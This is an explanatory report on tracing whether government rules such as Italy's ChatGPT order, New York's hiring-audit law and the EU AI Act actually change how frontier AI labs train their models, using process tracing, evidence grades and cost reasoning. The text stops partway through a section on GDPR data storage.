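# Tracing how government policy reaches training decisions inside frontier AI labs

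## How a frontier model is trained and where a government can act on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, called labs, build them. A policy lever is any means by which a government can influence a lab, such as a contract term, a liability rule or a reporting duty. Governments often use these levers to try to change the models themselves. This works only if the lever affects a training decision, meaning a choice about a model's data, what its training rewards, the size of its training run or the tests it must pass. A lab can satisfy many rules without changing any training decision, by publishing a policy or adding a filter.

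To illustrate the difference, suppose a government bans chatbots from telling users what dose of a prescription medicine to take. At what stage of making the model could a lab act on that rule, who would have to agree, and how hard would the change be to undo?

### How a lab makes a model

Developers start by collecting text, code and images from across the internet, which they then clean and filter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments, note that filtering can remove duplicates and harmful material, reduce copyright and privacy violations, and take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Labs also generate synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six fully open models and the roughly 10 trillion synthetic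 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the team generated for them. Research and data teams normally make these choices and can change them fairly easily before training starts. For the dosing rule, they could add a filter to remove drug leaflets and dosage tables. Deleting those files after a model has learned from them does not change the model.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Because pre-training uses most of the computing power, or compute, the K2 Team ran small experiments beforehand to settle its main choices, including the mix of data.

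A lab can change a training run partway through. The K2 Team changed the data mix of its largest model after about 7 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. It also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, roughly every 250 steps, and went back to an earlier one when hardware failed or the error suddenly jumped. In the first phase of the run, it rewound by more than one checkpoint interval 29 times. The longest rewind discarded 4,217 of 210,000 steps, about 2%. But rewinding cannot remove a subject that was in the data from the first day, because no checkpoint predates it. To be sure that a model never learned from the dosage tables, a lab would then have to start again.

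The leaders of the research organisation commit compute on this scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has to rank about 300 internal projects, according to the notes to Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed how they set those priorities in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). A government that wants to alter a pre-training run therefore has to influence a handful of people, preferably before the run begins.

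Some labs add a phase called mid-training that uses smaller, more specialised datasets. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training, and notes that the term has no standard definition. The lack of a standard definition makes a policy harder to trace, because a lab that reports no change to "pre-training" may still have changed what the model learned a few weeks later, during mid-training.

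All this produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, including which questions it declines. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards those that people, automatic checks or other models rate as good. The training objective is what training rewards, and some labs now publish part of it in a document with named writers. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Askell told Lawfare that some of the training simply teaches the model what the document contains, and that Anthropic also uses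 it throughout the rest of training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour and as a shared internal framework for training, evaluation and governance.

A lab would most naturally apply a rule about answers during post-training. It could add a line on dosing to its guidelines, produce examples of the model sending the user to a pharmacist, and reward similar answers. If the result turned out badly, the lab could try again from the same base model without repeating the pre-training run. Post-training of the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, though a frontier lab may well need longer.

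Labs test a model at every stage. Some tests are evaluation gates, meaning a bad result can stop or delay further training, internal use or release. Developers usually set the rules for these gates in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That committee can also delay a major release, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one exception, requiring the board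 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve as well if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

A lab can pause a model in the middle of training as well as at the end. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. So a lab can change its training plans at short notice and at real expense. OpenAI gave two reasons, a security incident involving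 the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might cross the highest cyber threshold in its own framework, and did not mention a law. If a cybersecurity statute had come into force that month, it would have been easy to credit the pause to the statute by mistake.

After the gates, the lab releases the model. Users interact with a system that combines the model with a chat interface, web access, filters and a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of every conversation). Engineers can change these additions quickly, and Bengio and colleagues describe how developers go on fine-tuning models and connecting them to fresh databases after release, without repeating pre-training. Further post-training can change a model enough to require new paperwork. OpenAI plans to update its risk report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if the basis for accepting the model's risks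 has been materially undermined, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a change in capabilities through post-training as an example. If a lab publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

### The five levers

Procurement terms are the conditions a government sets as a customer. A US executive order of July 2025, for instance, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Liability is the prospect of paying for harm after it happens. OpenAI faced it in August 2025, when the parents of a California teenager who died by suicide sued the company over their son's conversations with ChatGPT. Disclosure duties require a company to publish or report information. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework on how they handle catastrophic risk, according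 to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

Compute thresholds impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Funding conditions apply to developers who accept public money or computing time. In 2024, the European Commission gave four start-ups time on European supercomputers and expected them to release their models openly or publish their findings.

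These measures affect different stages. Bengio and colleagues judge that pre-training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute and data. A threshold set in FLOP directly concerns the size of a training run. A purchasing standard applies to the answers a model gives and lets the company decide how to produce them.

### The layers at which a lab can respond

A lab can comply with the dosing rule at any of six layers, listed below from least to most expensive.

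| Layer | What the lab could do about dosing | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish a policy on medical answers | The full text and, with archived copies, roughly when it changed |
| Terms of use | Forbid customers to seek or offer dosing advice | The full text, but little of the enforcement |
| System prompt and output filters | Tell the model in every conversation not to give doses; block answers that contain one | Refusals in the product, which may vanish under another form of access |
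| Post-training | Train the model to decline and refer the user to a pharmacist | Refusals that persist without the system prompt; perhaps a new line in the published guidelines |
| Training data | Filter dosage tables out of the corpus for the next model | Gaps in the next model's knowledge, with no sign of their cause |
| Pre-training run | Scrap the current base model and train a replacement on the filtered corpus | A delay or a new model, seldom with a reason |

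Most companies will make the cheapest change that satisfies the rule. If the rule bans one kind of answer, such as drug doses, that change is probably a filter. No company would retrain a model from scratch to stop it from naming doses, and a hospital that buys the same model may want it to know them.

Documents are the easiest layer to watch, but an outsider can follow edits to them closely and still learn nothing about training. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a website that keeps dated copies of company policy pages, recorded that between 2 June and 19 August 2026 OpenAI rearranged its safety page and replaced older featured publications with newer ones.

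It also matters who keeps the documents. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, and its legal function oversees the updates. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents. The dosing rule would presumably go first to a lawyer, at some distance from the people who rank research projects, and someone would then have to take it to the post-training team. Still, these documents can constrain developers. OpenAI commits in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has reduced that risk, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, as Kodama and Chen point out. Even then, the developer might add another filter rather than change how it trains the model.

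Filters are harder to identify from outside, because a refusal looks much the same whichever layer produced it. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described classifiers that would check prompts and answers in real time, backed by slower monitoring. Vetted partners could get adjusted safeguards, so a hospital could receive a dose that a member of the public is refused, even though both use the same model weights. A tester can ask the same question through the developer interface, without the chat product's system prompt. If the refusal persists, post-training is a likelier explanation, though the company may run filters there too.

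Details of post-training occasionally become public by accident. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a user who noticed Claude Opus 4.5 reciting what looked like a document about its own character. The user regenerated the answer ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one dropped parenthesis. Models do make up such documents, but rarely so consistently, so the user concluded that Anthropic had used this one in training. Willison waited to publish the story until Askell confirmed that the document was real. This is good evidence that the document existed, but it doesn't show why any particular sentence was included, which a claim about government influence would need to establish.

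Outsiders can study the innermost layers properly only when a developer makes them public. The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data along with its training logs and 380 checkpoints, so anyone with enough storage could search the data for dosage tables and test the model before and after a change of data. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers know far less about how most advanced models are developed, and least about those that companies use only internally. Trade secrets are part of the reason. If a commercial model turned out to know little about doses, an outsider could not tell whether the lab had filtered the data or the model was just bad at pharmacology.

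A lab may have reasons to change how it trains a model even when a filter or system prompt would satisfy a rule. Users find ways around filters, and anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without the lab's prompt or filters. A lab that releases weights therefore has to build refusals in through post-training or the training data if it wants the model to keep them. Some policy levers, such as compute thresholds, apply to training from the start. Which levers change how models are trained, and how would anyone know?

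## How to trace a rule to a training decision

Each frontier lab responds to many governments, customers and critics, and there are too few labs for statistics to isolate the effect of one rule on one company. Social scientists who study single cases use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking for the evidence that each link in the chain should have left. Collier (2011) complained in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it or applying it rigorously.

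### The procedure

For AI labs, the method comes down to seven steps. The imaginary ban on chatbots naming drug doses can illustrate them.

1. Quote the operative words of the rule, which are the words that oblige someone to do something. "A chatbot must not state a dose" governs answers. "A developer must not train on dosage tables" governs data. A preamble about patient safety obliges nobody to do anything.
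2. Name the training decision that the rule supposedly changed, who made it and when. Nobody can test the claim that a lab became more careful about medicine. It is possible to test the claim that its data team removed drug leaflets from the pre-training corpus in May.
3. Write out the chain link by link. A lawyer reads the rule, someone takes it to the post-training team, the team writes new examples, and the trained model declines to name doses.
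4. Find the cheapest sufficient response, meaning the least costly change that satisfies the rule. If an output filter would do, the claim needs a reason why the lab went further.
5. List rival causes. A hospital may have asked for the change, or a newspaper may have embarrassed the company. Researchers may have found that the model got doses wrong. The lab may have trained its models this way for years.
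6. Test each link by asking what evidence it should have left, and whether a rival cause would have left the same evidence.
7. Assign an evidence grade.

| Grade | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| No path | At least one link fails. For example, the lab made its decision before it could have known about the rule, or it added a filter and left training alone. |
| Possible | Every link is plausible and nothing contradicts it, but rival causes explain the evidence about as well. |
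| Supported | The timing and content of the change fit the rule, and at least one piece of evidence would be surprising if a rival cause were responsible. Some link still rests on inference or on the company's word. |
| Shown | Direct evidence covers every link, from the rule to the lab's decision and from the decision to the trained model. Rival causes cannot account for it. |

Each grade applies to one claim about one training decision, so the same rule can be graded "supported" for its effect on post-training and "no path" for its effect on pre-training. The whole chain gets the grade of its weakest link. Labs publish so little about training that a lack of published evidence seldom justifies "no path". A plausible claim with no evidence for or against it is graded "possible". A grade of "no path" doesn't mean that the rule failed, because the government may have wanted only a filter.

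### When a lab would change its training

Step four matters most when the change is expensive. A lab has a financial reason to change its training if

p × F + q × R > C

Here F is the penalty, p is the chance of paying it, R is the revenue the lab could lose, and q is the chance of losing it. C is the net cost of the change: computing power, staff time, delay and any loss of quality, minus whatever the lab gains, such as customers who prefer the new model. The second condition is that no cheaper response will do.

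Penalties differ widely between jurisdictions. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen.

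Suppose a lab has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU. Its maximum EU fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the lab estimates a 5% chance of the maximum fine and a 2% chance that the Commission keeps its model off the European market for a year, its expected loss is €30 million in fines and €80 million in sales, a total of €110 million. In California, a 5% chance of one maximum fine gives an expected loss of $50,000, assuming that no sales are at risk there.

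An extra round of post-training at a net cost of €20 million would make sense under the European rule. It would not make sense under the Californian rule, even if the lab were certain to be fined for ten violations. Scrapping a pre-training run and starting again, at a net cost of €500 million, would not make sense under either rule. The chance of a year-long European ban would have to rise to about 12% to justify it. If the Commission would accept a filter that costs €1 million, the lab will presumably add the filter and leave training unchanged, regardless of the other figures.

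Companies don't calculate this neatly. Some obey laws because they are laws, and some fear bad publicity more than fines. But the arithmetic gives a first guess at which claims to doubt. For example, the claim that a million-dollar penalty made a lab repeat a pre-training run would need very good evidence.

### Testing the links

Some evidence should change a reader's mind far more than other evidence. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a guide for evaluators, describes four kinds of test.

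A straw in the wind is evidence that gives a claim some support without settling it. An example would be a lab mentioning the dosing rule in a blog post the same week it released a more cautious model. The lab might have mentioned the rule simply to please the regulator.

A hoop test is one that a true claim has to pass. If the rule made the lab drop its dosage tables, the data team must have dropped them after someone at the lab learned the rule was coming. If the team dropped them earlier, the claim is false. The right order is only weak evidence for the claim, because every other decision the lab made after learning of the rule also fits that order.

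According to BetterEvaluation, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation without eliminating it. An email telling the data team to remove the tables because of the rule would pass. For AI labs, not finding such an email usually weakens the explanation only slightly, because most internal emails never leave the company.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. The lab's actions would provide such a test if it trained two versions of a model, removed the tables only from the one it sold in the country with the rule, and recorded the rule as its reason. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely get such evidence, and people studying AI labs from outside will probably get it even less often.

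Bayes' rule expresses the same differences in numbers. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the dosing rule made the lab change its data, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a former employee publishes an email that gives the rule as the reason. The analyst estimates that such an email had a 20% chance of surfacing if the rule did cause the change, and a 1% chance if it didn't. The 1% allows for the possibility that a manager cited the rule as cover for a decision made for other reasons. The email is therefore 20 times as likely if the rule caused the change, so the analyst multiplies the odds by 20 to get 5 to 1, or about 83%.

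If no email had surfaced, the analyst would have divided 80% by 99% instead. The odds would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.20, and the analyst's belief in the claim from 20% to 17%. So the analyst's view would change a great deal if the email were found but very little if it weren't. A hoop test works the other way round. If the data team froze the corpus before anyone had drafted the rule, the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim were true is close to zero, so the new odds are also close to zero.

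The numbers are guesses, and their main use is to make an analyst consider how likely the evidence would be under a rival cause. They also discourage double counting, such as treating five news articles that quote the same spokesperson as five pieces of evidence instead of one.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about it in the press. In *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. One ground was that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The president also objected that OpenAI did not tell people about the collection or check users' ages, and that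 ChatGPT got facts about people wrong. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set the conditions for lifting the ban. It listed nine measures and gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out the first seven. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and service resumed that day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined the company, records OpenAI's answer to each demand.

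| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did | What the change touched |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data in training, visible before sign-up | Published new policy pages and moved the links | Documents and interface |
| A legal basis other than contract for training on users' data | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent | Documents |
| A way for anyone, including non-users, to object to training on their data | Added an online form | Data for future models |
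| A way for users to object to training on their chats | Gave an existing opt-out form more prominence | Data for future models, but through an earlier practice |
| Correction of false personal data, or deletion if correction is impossible | Took requests by form and email; was still studying correction in April | Post-training or an output filter |
| An age gate at once and a plan for age verification | Asked for a date of birth or confirmation of age; later hired a firm to check ages in Italy | Interface |
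| An information campaign agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement | Public information |

None of the nine measures required OpenAI to delete a dataset, retrain a model or withdraw one. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the ban. The claim that the order changed their pre-training therefore gets "no path".

The form for non-users is the requirement most likely to have changed training data. The Garante's order required "a tool by which they can exercise their right to object". The matching training decision is to leave a person's data out of future training sets. OpenAI told the Garante that a dedicated team reviews deletion requests, and that it honours them by keeping the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filtering it from the data for future models. It is not known when OpenAI first used a filtered dataset in a training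 run.

Most other explanations for the opt-out form look weak. Customer demand is an unlikely cause because the form is for people who don't use ChatGPT. Earlier practice is ruled out because OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that it had no opt-out for non-users until after the Garante intervened. That admission is close to conclusive evidence that the order led to the form. OpenAI had some incentive to credit the Garante, since remedies could reduce its fine, but elsewhere in the same proceedings it kept insisting that its safeguards predated the order.

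The link between the form and the training data is weaker because it depends on OpenAI's own account. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the company had filtered a person's data out of training or only blocked their name in ChatGPT's answers. The claim that the order led OpenAI to remove some non-users' data from later training sets is therefore rated "supported".

Even if the claim is true, the effect on the models may have been tiny. OpenAI said that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It also argued that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because models need it to learn how language works.

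Italy's order against ChatGPT did not create the users' opt-out from training. According to OpenAI's later defence, users had been able to opt out through customer support since the launch in November 2022 and through an online form since February 2023. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a form that filters users' chats out of the training data among the changes at relaunch, which makes it sound like a result of the ban. OpenAI's wording at the time was more careful. In the Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), the company promised "greater visibility" for its user opt-out form and a new form for objections to the use of personal data in training. It is "possible" that the order led more people to opt out and so kept more chats out of training.

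By November 2023, OpenAI was telling the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it corrected false statements about people where possible, for example by fine-tuning the model, and otherwise filtered the personal information out of its answers. Filtering takes much less work than fine-tuning, and no published evidence shows how often the company chose to fine-tune.

The cost condition helps explain why OpenAI acted within a month. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy in March 2023, and the ban cut them all off at once. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also set up a task force, so OpenAI may have feared losing access to other countries. Adding a few forms and notices cost very little by comparison. The Garante had not asked OpenAI to repeat a pre-training run, which would have cost a great deal. The published decision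 redacts OpenAI's Italian revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much was at stake.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for failing to establish a legal basis before training, informing people poorly and lacking age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March bug to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for running an information campaign without the Garante's agreement.

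The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. It held that the Garante should have handed the whole case to Ireland once Ireland's data protection authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules on training data. The Garante has since temporarily removed the decision from its website, and *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) summed up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Other privacy cases raise the question of training data more directly.

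The annulment doesn't affect the explanation for OpenAI's April 2023 changes, because OpenAI made them before the fine, to get its service back. The Garante's findings no longer have legal force, but its decision is still useful for tracing because it records in detail what OpenAI told a regulator.

### Which evidence to trust

The Italian record is unusually full, but most of it is OpenAI's own statements. In principle, there are better sources on why a lab changed its training, and they rank roughly as follows.

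The first method is court discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can force the other to hand over internal documents. People usually wrote these documents before they knew their reasons would be disputed. But somebody has to sue over the right question, and courts often keep the documents sealed.

Whistleblowers are the next source, because they may have witnessed the decision. California protects employees who work on risk when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, as Kodama and Chen explain. It also protects any California-based employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. Because these protections concern reports to officials and colleagues, the public may hear about a report years later or never. An employee may also know about only one step between the rule and the training decision.

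System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, rank third. Each is dated and describes a particular model, and a false statement in one could harm the developer. But the developer decides what to include, and it may describe a new data filter without explaining why it added one.

Measured model behaviour ranks fourth as evidence that a rule led to a training decision, though it would rank near the top as evidence that the model changed at all. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement, and the company can't edit the result. But a new refusal looks the same whether a law, a customer or an embarrassing headline prompted it.

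Company statements to the press and public rank last. They often give a reason, but usually one that suits the company. Statements to a regulator are better evidence, because the regulator can ask follow-up questions, demand documents and penalize a company for not answering. OpenAI gave the Garante a written assessment of why it had a legitimate interest in training on personal data. The document had no date, so the Garante refused to accept it as proof that the assessment predated the launch. OpenAI later said the first draft was from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT came out.

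### Three ways tracing goes wrong

The most common mistake is to assume that a rule caused a training decision because the decision came later. In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that website owners could block GPTBot, the program that collects web pages for its models. The ban may not have led to this control, even though the control affects training data and appears in the file after the ban. None of the nine measures dealt with website owners, and publishers had their own reasons to want the control.

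Dates can also mislead by chance. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. If the paperwork had taken a week longer, the subsidiary would look like a response to the order. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026, the same month the EU's enforcement powers took effect. Unless documents surface that connect the two, the claim that the AI Act caused the pause is "possible" at most.

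The opposite mistake is to miss changes that a lab made in anticipation of enforcement. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were supposed to follow it from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. A study that compared models from just before and just after August 2026 might find no difference and conclude that the rules had no effect.

The Italian case is similar. OpenAI and its outside lawyers began documenting the company's legal basis for training on 11 January 2023, well before the ban. The ban can't have caused that work, but the EU data protection law it relied on very probably did, since OpenAI described the work as a duty under that law. A researcher should therefore apply the hoop test on timing from the date when the lab could first have seen the rule coming, which may be the date of the first serious draft.

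Finally, a rule may copy what a lab already does. The Garante told OpenAI to let users object to training on their chats, and OpenAI had complied by May 2023, largely because it had offered an opt-out since launch. Laws that require safety frameworks raise the same problem, because some labs had published theirs first. An analyst needs copies of the lab's policies and forms from before the rule's first draft, because comparing the lab's conduct with the rule's text can't show which came first. The analyst should then look for later practices that don't appear in those copies.

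## How to tell a changed practice from changed paperwork

Suppose a lab responds to the ban on naming drug doses by publishing a medical safety policy and appointing an officer to oversee it, but trains its next model exactly as before. This is symbolic compliance. The lab has adopted the documents and offices the rule requires without changing the practice the rule targets. Sociologists were studying this behaviour in schools, hospitals and businesses decades before anyone regulated AI.

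### Why organisations adopt the form of a rule

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts, programmes and stated policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because courts, professions and the public expect it, whether or not it helps with the work. The structure brings trust and money, and helps protect against claims of negligence. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and following them closely can hinder the work. Organisations therefore let their work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers inspect the work less, goals become vague, and staff solve problems informally.

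This can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan described a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which staff and outsiders assume that the professionals are doing their jobs and avoid checking. The lab's executives might believe that the medical safety officer has dealt with doses, while the officer believes that the post-training team has.

The theory also suggests that decoupling is more likely where an organisation's output is hard to judge. Schools and research units are in this position, so they depend more on looking right and less on results than organisations whose customers can easily judge what they produce. By that logic, a lab could more easily fake a change in its training data, which almost nobody outside can see, than a change in its model's answers, which any customer can test. This is only a prediction, since Meyer and Rowan offered examples but no measurements.

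Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) uses her work to explain how companies can shape the meaning of a law. When a law is vague, companies set up procedures to satisfy it. Courts may then treat those procedures as evidence of due diligence, even if nothing else has changed. If every lab met a vague duty to "manage medical risk" with a policy and an annual review, a judge might eventually decide that the duty requires nothing more.

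Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) described a different gap, where an organisation really carries out a practice but it does not serve its stated end. A lab might follow a rule by removing every dosage table from its training data, yet the model could still learn the same doses from pharmacists' forum posts. The rule would have changed a training decision without making patients safer.

### New York's hiring law

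New York City began enforcing a law on hiring software in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate further. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its audit reports a ratio far below 0.8.

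For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

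The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below that. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit that uses them as evidence could cost far more than the city's fines, which have a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

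A later official review suggests that some of the silence was noncompliance. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had already checked. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential ones, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a summary by the vendor AI Audits USA. These problems all concern compliance with the audit law, so they don't show whether hiring became fairer.

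The claim that the law led software vendors to train fairer models is "possible". Vendors have a motive, since employers presumably prefer a tool that scores above 0.8. But the duties fall on employers, most of whom lease their tools and cannot retrain them, and the published audits include no baseline from before the law. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York. This was a real change in how the company hires, but it required no change to any model.

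### Inside AI companies

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry staff who work on fairness, transparency, safety and similar concerns, covering research up to August 2025. In the early studies, enthusiasts often tested for bias on their own initiative. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated roles, steering committees, mandatory checklists and routine tests. But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff worried that reviews were turning into box-ticking, and the few companies with formal review boards often gave those boards no clear authority.

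Meyer and Rowan would have predicted roughly this, but most of the evidence is what staff told interviewers, and only three papers reported observing people as they worked. Few of the studies cover generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier labs. The findings are a reason to suspect decoupling at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they don't show that it happens there.

A much smaller study, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), looked at which legal duties developers take seriously. In a 90-minute workshop, eight staff at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training discussed 14 duties from the EU AI Act and charted their ideas for meeting them by effort and impact.

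Some duties matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires certain systems to log events automatically, and the engineers had been planning a logging tool to trace errors that customers reported, so they installed one tool for both purposes. Other duties described what the company already did. Its product made clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this. But the staff rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact. The developers called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible".

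These results suggest that developers put real effort into duties they might have met anyway, which makes a law's effects hard to trace. When only the law requires the work, a change is easier to attribute to the law, but developers are more likely to change only their paperwork.

The startup is only loosely comparable to a frontier lab. It had about ten people in development and related roles, and one of the researchers was also its AI governance officer. Its products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing for duties that mostly did not apply to it. It also built on other companies' models, which left the team unsure what data governance meant for them. A lab that trains its own models might find the data governance duty more useful or more burdensome.

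### What model owners wrote about the AI Act

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for reactions to the Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They collected more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe their uploads. Collection ended in September 2026, the month after the European Commission's power to fine took effect.

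Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said they complied, and others told users that compliance was the users' job. In nine cards, owners argued that the Act or part of it did not apply. One of these arguments relied on a compute threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act's definition.

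Owners may be doing more than they write down. A developer can publish a summary of training data without naming the Act, and the search would miss it. Many open models are also exempt from some of the duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read only the titles and messages of repository changes, so they could have missed a substantive change with an uninformative description.

They found one owner that did more than add a sentence. It withdrew two old image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to tidy up its range. Withdrawing outdated models takes little effort, and it doesn't show that the owner trained its newer ones differently.

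### European firms stored less data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers much better evidence of a change in practice. For *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues obtained records of how much data firms stored and how much computing they did with a large cloud provider. The provider kept these records to bill its customers, so firms had no reason to make them look better for a regulator.

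The researchers compared about 16,300 European firms with about 16,400 American ones. Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the American firms to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law:

effect = (European firms after − European firms before) − (American firms after − American firms before)

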